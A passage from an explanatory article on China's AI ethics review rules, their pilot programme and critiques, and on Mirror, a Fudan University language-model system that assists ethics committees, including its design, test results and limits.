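After approval, the project leader must report changes in ethical risk, and the committee keeps checking the project as it would under the 2023 Review Measures. If the risks of a listed project change significantly, the project needs a new review and another expert re-review.

If the trial succeeds and the company offers the chatbot to the public with a new version every month, five or six versions could appear between the six-monthly checks on a listed project. Two members can clear small changes without a full meeting, but someone first has to recognise that a change matters. The developers may see an update that makes the chatbot warmer and more talkative as a minor improvement, but it could make lonely users more dependent on it.

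The rules also do not specify when a development project ends and ordinary use begins. A committee could reasonably treat monthly updates as continuing development. It is less clear that another hospital that only buys the finished chatbot needs its own review, although its patients may differ from those in the trial.

Anonymised data create a similar problem, because someone may later combine them with other records and identify the people again. Ma Jie, who proposed adaptive review, criticises rules that let an organisation remove names from a dataset once and then treat its duties as finished. A committee that approved storing the chatbot's anonymous conversations would need to review the decision if the company wanted to share the conversations or merge them with other data.

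### The pilot programme

MIIT began testing the new system in May 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the programme starts in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI innovation. These regions are to refine local rules, help institutions set up committees, explore service centres and turn experience from reviews into technical standards. The plan also includes a national network to monitor ethical risks and give early warnings. Xinhua names emotional dependence, which the companion chatbot could cause, as one of the risks behind the programme.

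It is not yet clear whether the programme's reviews change what developers do. At a press conference on 26 August, MIIT said it was organising review and related services in several cities, according to Beijing News' *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), which reported no results. The committees' annual reports could help officials count the projects that committees change or refuse.

Meanwhile, guidance for particular technologies is growing. On 1 December, Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) announced ethical guidance for the development of intelligent robots.

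### Whether review is only a formality

Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, doubts that China's existing reviews control AI risks well. In *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review System*, Zhao (2025) argues that review is often a formality because confusion about its purpose leaves its scope, standards and procedure vague. Social ethics also lacks the force of law, so a committee's judgement may have weak consequences.

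Zhao wants reviewers to judge whether an innovation is reasonable, and authorities to consider that judgement together with a safety assessment when deciding what to do. Review would focus on new ways of applying AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and the work of technology companies powerful enough to act as gatekeepers. Only institutions in sensitive fields would have to set up a review committee. Committees would have fewer routine cases and more time for difficult ones, but a harmful project might escape review because it looked ordinary at first.

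The article appeared before the 2025 draft, and the 2026 AI Measures address part of it. The six aspects give reviewers more specific questions, and service centres could help institutions whose members lack technical knowledge. Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, defends the new rules in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), saying that they fill gaps in the general system and take account of how fast AI changes. Wei also wants companies and universities to develop technical tools, such as methods for explaining AI decisions and detecting deepfakes, because written rules are not enough.

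Those changes improve what reviewers know and look for. They do less about weak consequences for violations, because the 2026 AI Measures create no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A company that breaks privacy law may be punished under that law, but it is less clear which penalty would apply to a company whose chatbot follows the data rules while encouraging dependence.

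### Harms beyond the research participants

Research ethics committees, however diligent, may be the wrong bodies to review some of AI's effects. They developed largely to protect people who take part in studies, and they can check whether a patient understands a trial and whether its risks are acceptable. But a companion chatbot may also affect people outside the trial, and participants' consent can't settle whether those effects are acceptable. For instance, insurers might stop paying for human therapists, or teenagers might come to prefer the chatbot to their friends.

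*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop held in Oxford in March 2024 about how well ethics committees are suited to reviewing AI research. The researchers and committee members who attended generally agreed that existing principles and procedures were a good basis for reviewing AI. But they worried that the process was too slow, because the best AI technique for a study might change between approval and the start of the work. They also found wider social and environmental effects much harder to turn into practical recommendations. For example, they knew of no guidance for comparing the energy used by a cancer study with that used by an art project. The workshop is useful evidence of what practitioners find difficult, although most of them were judging a system they worked in.

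The participants recommended fairly modest responses to these problems: a specialist advisory panel, training for committee members, a register of AI studies and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change. Oxford has begun to act on several of these. The participants also warned against treating every project that uses AI as high-risk, since a tool that helps turn findings into art needs less scrutiny than one that diagnoses patients. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders, data-access committees and the bodies that approve new technologies may be better placed to address the wider effects, especially if they work together.

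China's rules include public order and sustainable development in the scope of ethics review, along with the protection of participants, so committee members can raise a project's effects on therapists or teenagers. But each committee sees only its own institution's projects. Ten hospitals could each approve a reasonable chatbot and together make human care harder to find. Service centres and the planned monitoring network may detect such patterns sooner because they can compare many projects.

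A more radical objection comes from within Wang's institute. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on the risks of superintelligence, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can change how people think and feel through continued interaction, so nobody can reliably estimate the risk in advance. They discuss a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later died by suicide. His father then sued Google. Wang is not listed as a writer or adviser of the report.

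If they are right, a committee cannot establish before the trial that a companion chatbot is safe, but it can require the hospital to measure dependence regularly, keep a doctor in contact with each patient and stop the trial at an agreed warning sign. Those conditions would protect patients in the trial. After a public release, the company would need comparable checks for users who have no doctor monitoring them.

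## Mirror, the AI system for ethics review that Wang's institute helped to build

Setting and checking such conditions takes time. The number of cases before Chinese committees surged as review spread from medicine to other research, according to Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025), which announced Mirror (一鉴). Wang's institute built this AI system with Fudan's computer scientists and life scientists and with Zhongshan Hospital, a Fudan affiliate.

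*Mirror*, the system's technical paper (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), has Wang and the computer scientist Xingjun Ma as corresponding authors and Yu-Gang Jiang, a vice-president of Fudan, as a co-author. It describes reviewers who must compare long applications with several layers of law and guidance, often in a hurry. The work tires them, slows decisions and makes it harder to treat similar projects alike. The paper attributes the strain to committees' limited capacity rather than to the idea of ethics review, which fits Wang's defence of committees.

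### How the first version works

The team presented Mirror in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its core is a language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. That is small by current standards, so a hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep confidential applications in-house.

The developers started with Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on research ethics. They collected 22,424 documents, mostly papers and books, and used Doubao, another company's model, to turn them into 41,218 questions with answers and written reasoning. Only about a tenth of the questions came from regulations and guidelines. Mirror's training drew more on published writing about ethics than on committees' decisions, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real committee files, which are confidential, are underrepresented.

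Four modules work with this model. The rule updater regularly collects new laws and policies. The graph builder splits them into separate duties and rewrites each in four parts: a condition, the person or body concerned, a word such as "must" or "may", and an action. It merges duplicates and stores the results as a graph that links people and institutions to the actions the rules require, allow or forbid. Experts correct the conditions, which the software gets wrong most often. The rules are stored outside the language model, so the developers don't have to retrain it when a regulation changes.

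When an application arrives, the rule matcher identifies the type of study and the people and institutions involved. It then selects every rule that applies to them in that type of study, without estimating which rules matter most. The developers chose this approach because a missed duty is worse than an unnecessary check.

The rule reviewer takes the selected rules one at a time. It searches the application for relevant passages, narrows twenty candidates to five, and gives these to the language model along with the rule. The model decides whether the application complies and explains why.

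### An illustration: a study that reuses hospital scans

Suppose radiologists want to use 20,000 chest scans from past patients to train software to detect early lung cancer. No patient needs a new scan, but the project falls under the 2023 Review Measures because it uses personal data. The University of Science and Technology of China's guide for applicants also requires an ethics application for any modelling based on existing patient records.

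On 27 August 2026, the science ministry published national guidance for this kind of research. Wang belongs to the national ethics committee's medical subcommittee, which drafted the guidance. According to Science and Technology Daily, it treats informed consent as central to review but specifies when researchers may do without it. It also requires them to remove identifying details irreversibly.

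The radiologists upload their research plan, their data plan and their request to proceed without new consent. The matcher classifies the project as medical research on existing data and selects the rules for researchers, patients and the hospital. One rule, in the four-part form, might read: if a study uses patients' images, the researchers must irreversibly remove identifying details.

The reviewer module finds a sentence in the data plan saying that the team will delete names but keep hospital numbers, so that the team can check later who developed cancer. Anyone with access to the hospital's records could use those numbers to identify the patients. Mirror should mark the rule as broken, cite it, quote the sentence and attach a risk level. If the request gives no valid reason for skipping consent, Mirror should list that as a second problem.

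The final report begins with a summary of the main risks, and an appendix gives the result for every rule. The committee could ask for a better data plan before it meets. But Mirror checks the application, not the scans. If the team wrote in the plan that it had removed the hospital numbers when it hadn't, the system would probably find nothing wrong.

### The pilots and version 2.0

Fudan University and Zhongshan Hospital were the first to try Mirror. Fudan reports strong endorsements from ethics experts, but gives no figures for time saved or mistakes caught. The hospital isn't an independent judge either, since a member of its ethics committee co-wrote the technical paper.

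The team launched version 2.0 on 17 July 2026. It is now in use at Fudan and at a national pilot base for medical AI, which Zhongshan Hospital leads. City News Service's *National AI Application Pilot Base Unveils Phased Achievements to Boost Public Health* (2026) describes the base as a shared platform for computing power, medical data, large models and clinical testing.

The first version mainly reviewed basic research. Fudan University lists six areas for the second version: life sciences, biomedicine, medical devices, organ transplantation, ethics review for journals, and medical AI. However, the developers have calibrated the rules only for basic research and medical AI, and are still developing them for the other five areas. Mirror may therefore be less reliable for a transplant committee than for a committee reviewing diagnostic software.

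Version 2.0 can do a preliminary review, identify risks, write a report, answer questions during the review and check for missing documents. The developers trained it on feedback from experts so that its priorities and wording would be closer to the experts' own. Institutions can add their own rules.

The main addition to Mirror is medical AI, which the team presents as a response to the 2026 AI Measures. Wang told CCTV News, the state broadcaster's news service, that the system now examines problems created by AI as well as traditional ethical ones. She hopes to offer it to countries in the Global South to support their reviews of AI. It would need local rules because laws on consent and data differ between countries.

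### What the tests found

Ding and colleagues first gave Mirror's language model and several others 8,498 questions on research ethics and its regulation. When the models answered directly, Mirror's scored 76% on general research ethics and 66% on regulation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower, at 73% and 62%, and the original Qwen3-8B scored much lower, at 65% and 54%.

The order changed when the models reasoned step by step before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese open model, scored 83% and 82%, while Mirror's scores fell to 69% and 63%. Ding and colleagues suggest that the reasoning they trained Mirror on did not fit the way Qwen3 already reasoned. Fudan's 2025 announcement that Mirror had overtaken mainstream Chinese open models is therefore true only for some comparisons. Doubao also wrote the general questions and graded the open-ended answers, which may have favoured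 a model trained on Doubao's writing.

A second test is closer to committee work. Experts marked the rule violations in 100 real, anonymised applications. The researchers measured each model's recall (the share of those violations it found) and precision (the share of its warnings that were correct). They tested the general models twice, first unaided and then with Mirror's rules and search system.

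| Language model | Recall, unaided | Precision, unaided | Recall, with Mirror's system | Precision, with Mirror's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 22% | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 33% | 46% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 18% | 55% | 61% |
| Mirror's own model | not tested | not tested | 94% | 76% |

The rules and search system made a large difference to every general model. The extra training also mattered. Mirror's own model, a retrained Qwen3-8B, found far more violations than the original did with the same rules and search system. At these rates, if a committee's applications contained 100 violations, Mirror would correctly flag 94 of them and raise about 29 false alarms. Checking a false alarm takes a few minutes, but a reviewer who trusts the report may never look for the six violations it missed.

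The results are good for a small model, but they come from the system's developers, and most of the applications were fairly standard life-science studies. High-risk clinical trials and sensitive social research were largely missing. The researchers did not run DeepSeek-R1 on the applications, and much stronger models have come out since GPT-4.1. They also did not compare committees working with and without Mirror, the comparison a hospital would most want to see.

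### Checking rules and weighing values

The scan study shows a limit of rule-checking. Suppose the radiologists correct their data plan and irreversibly remove every identifying detail. Their software then finds a probable tumour that a doctor missed two years ago. Nobody can warn the patient, because the scan can no longer be traced to a person. The plan complies with the privacy rule, but that rule conflicts with a duty to help someone who may be seriously ill.

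A committee could look for a compromise, such as letting a trusted office in the hospital hold the key to the patients' identities. It would have to decide whether the chance of helping a few patients justifies a greater privacy risk for all 20,000, and whether the guidance permits it. A rule matcher can find the relevant rules, but those rules may not specify how much weight to give each interest.

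The developers recognise this limit and have built a separate committee mode for difficult projects. Six AI agents take the roles of an ethicist, a life scientist, a doctor, a lawyer, a specialist in the project's field and a member of the public. Each examines the project on ten subjects, including consent, fairness and conflicts of interest. They then question another agent that plays the lead researcher. A secretary agent records what remains unresolved, including disagreements.

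The researchers tried this mode on ten invented proposals and described two of the results. For a proposed study of a hereditary disease in families, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model raised the usual points about consent and privacy. Mirror also identified the risk that genetic tests might reveal that a man was not a child's biological father, and the lack of a plan for telling the family or supporting them. For a proposed trial of a traditional herbal formula, Mirror's review included a request for safety evidence on each ingredient, while the other models found no major problem.

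These are useful questions that a busy human committee could easily miss, so a language model can do more than match a text to rules. But two examples chosen by the developers can't show how often it does so. In both cases, Mirror found a missing safeguard and did not have to choose between two goods, as the committee has to in the scan study.

The simulated committee also lacks some of the diversity of a real one. The developers met the rule on gender diversity by randomly assigning each agent a gender. All the agents rely on the same specialised model for ethical guidance, so they may share its blind spots. Wang's 2022 paper called this problem homogeneity.

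### Arguments for and against automated review

One argument for using language models is that they could give researchers better early advice. *Chat-IRB?*, a 2025 proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that Ding and colleagues discuss, recommended adapting models to the needs of ethics boards but did not test one. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents a working prototype for the social sciences and humanities. Researchers enter a proposal, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 compares it with standards such as the Declaration of Helsinki, which governs medical research on people. The prototype's developers chose Claude partly because Anthropic tries to train it to balance competing moral principles. They tell users to consult their own ethics committee as well.

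Several agents may also find more than a single agent does. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a test in which language models listed the ethical requirements for two AI applications. A group of agents found 81% of the expected requirements, while a single model found 75%. The gain was modest and the test was small, and the researchers concluded that the system was still too unreliable to work without human oversight.

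Some objections concern what AI is able to do. *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2023) described language models as far from replacing ethics reviewers, though useful for finding patterns and explaining unfamiliar fields. Models have improved greatly since then, and Mirror's question about paternity involved the kind of analysis of consequences that the paper treated as beyond them. Zheng Qinghua, an engineer and the Party secretary of Tongji University, raised a deeper objection at a forum that Wang's institute co-hosted in November 2025. According to Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025), he said that human values are complex and ambiguous, while AI seeks precision. Mirror's yes-or-no verdicts are open to this criticism, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a benefit justifies a risk.

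Deliberation can also change a project in ways that a compliance report may not. Bernstein, Rajala and Levi (2021), in *ESR*, describe a human panel at Stanford University that discusses the social harms of AI research with the people proposing it. Researchers must complete this process before they receive money from a major AI funding programme. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers felt that it had influenced their project's design. An AI system might prompt similar changes, but Mirror's developers have not measured this.

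Faster initial review could also draw attention away from what happens after approval. Wu Simin (2026), in *罕见病IIT风险高发，国家卫健委强调“全过程”伦理审查*, reports that one leading hospital in Shenzhen did follow-up reviews of all its registered drug trials but fewer than 10% of the studies its own doctors had started. The Shanghai gene-therapy case shows why follow-up matters. Mirror's document check might have flagged the unfinished toxicity report before the committee approved the study, but people still had to submit the macaque results once they arrived and stop the treatment.

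### Who remains responsible

The 2023 Review Measures leave responsibility with the institution and require two committee members even for the quicker review of low-risk projects. A hospital could use Mirror to prepare the members' decision, but could not lawfully replace them with it.

Wang's team takes the same position in public. When Fudan announced version 2.0, it said that Mirror assists committees and does not replace them. The technical paper goes further in places, describing the low-risk mode as automating review, although it also presents the whole system as support. In her comments on the medical imaging guidance, Wang placed the duty on people, saying that ethics committees should apply professional and careful standards and get better at handling risks as they change.

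Committee members' signatures offer little protection if they simply accept Mirror's report. Mirror cites the rule and quotes the passage behind each finding, so members can check its warnings quickly, but it is harder to check what it has missed. A committee could reduce the risk of overlooking problems by asking at least one member to read each application and write down any concerns before opening the report.
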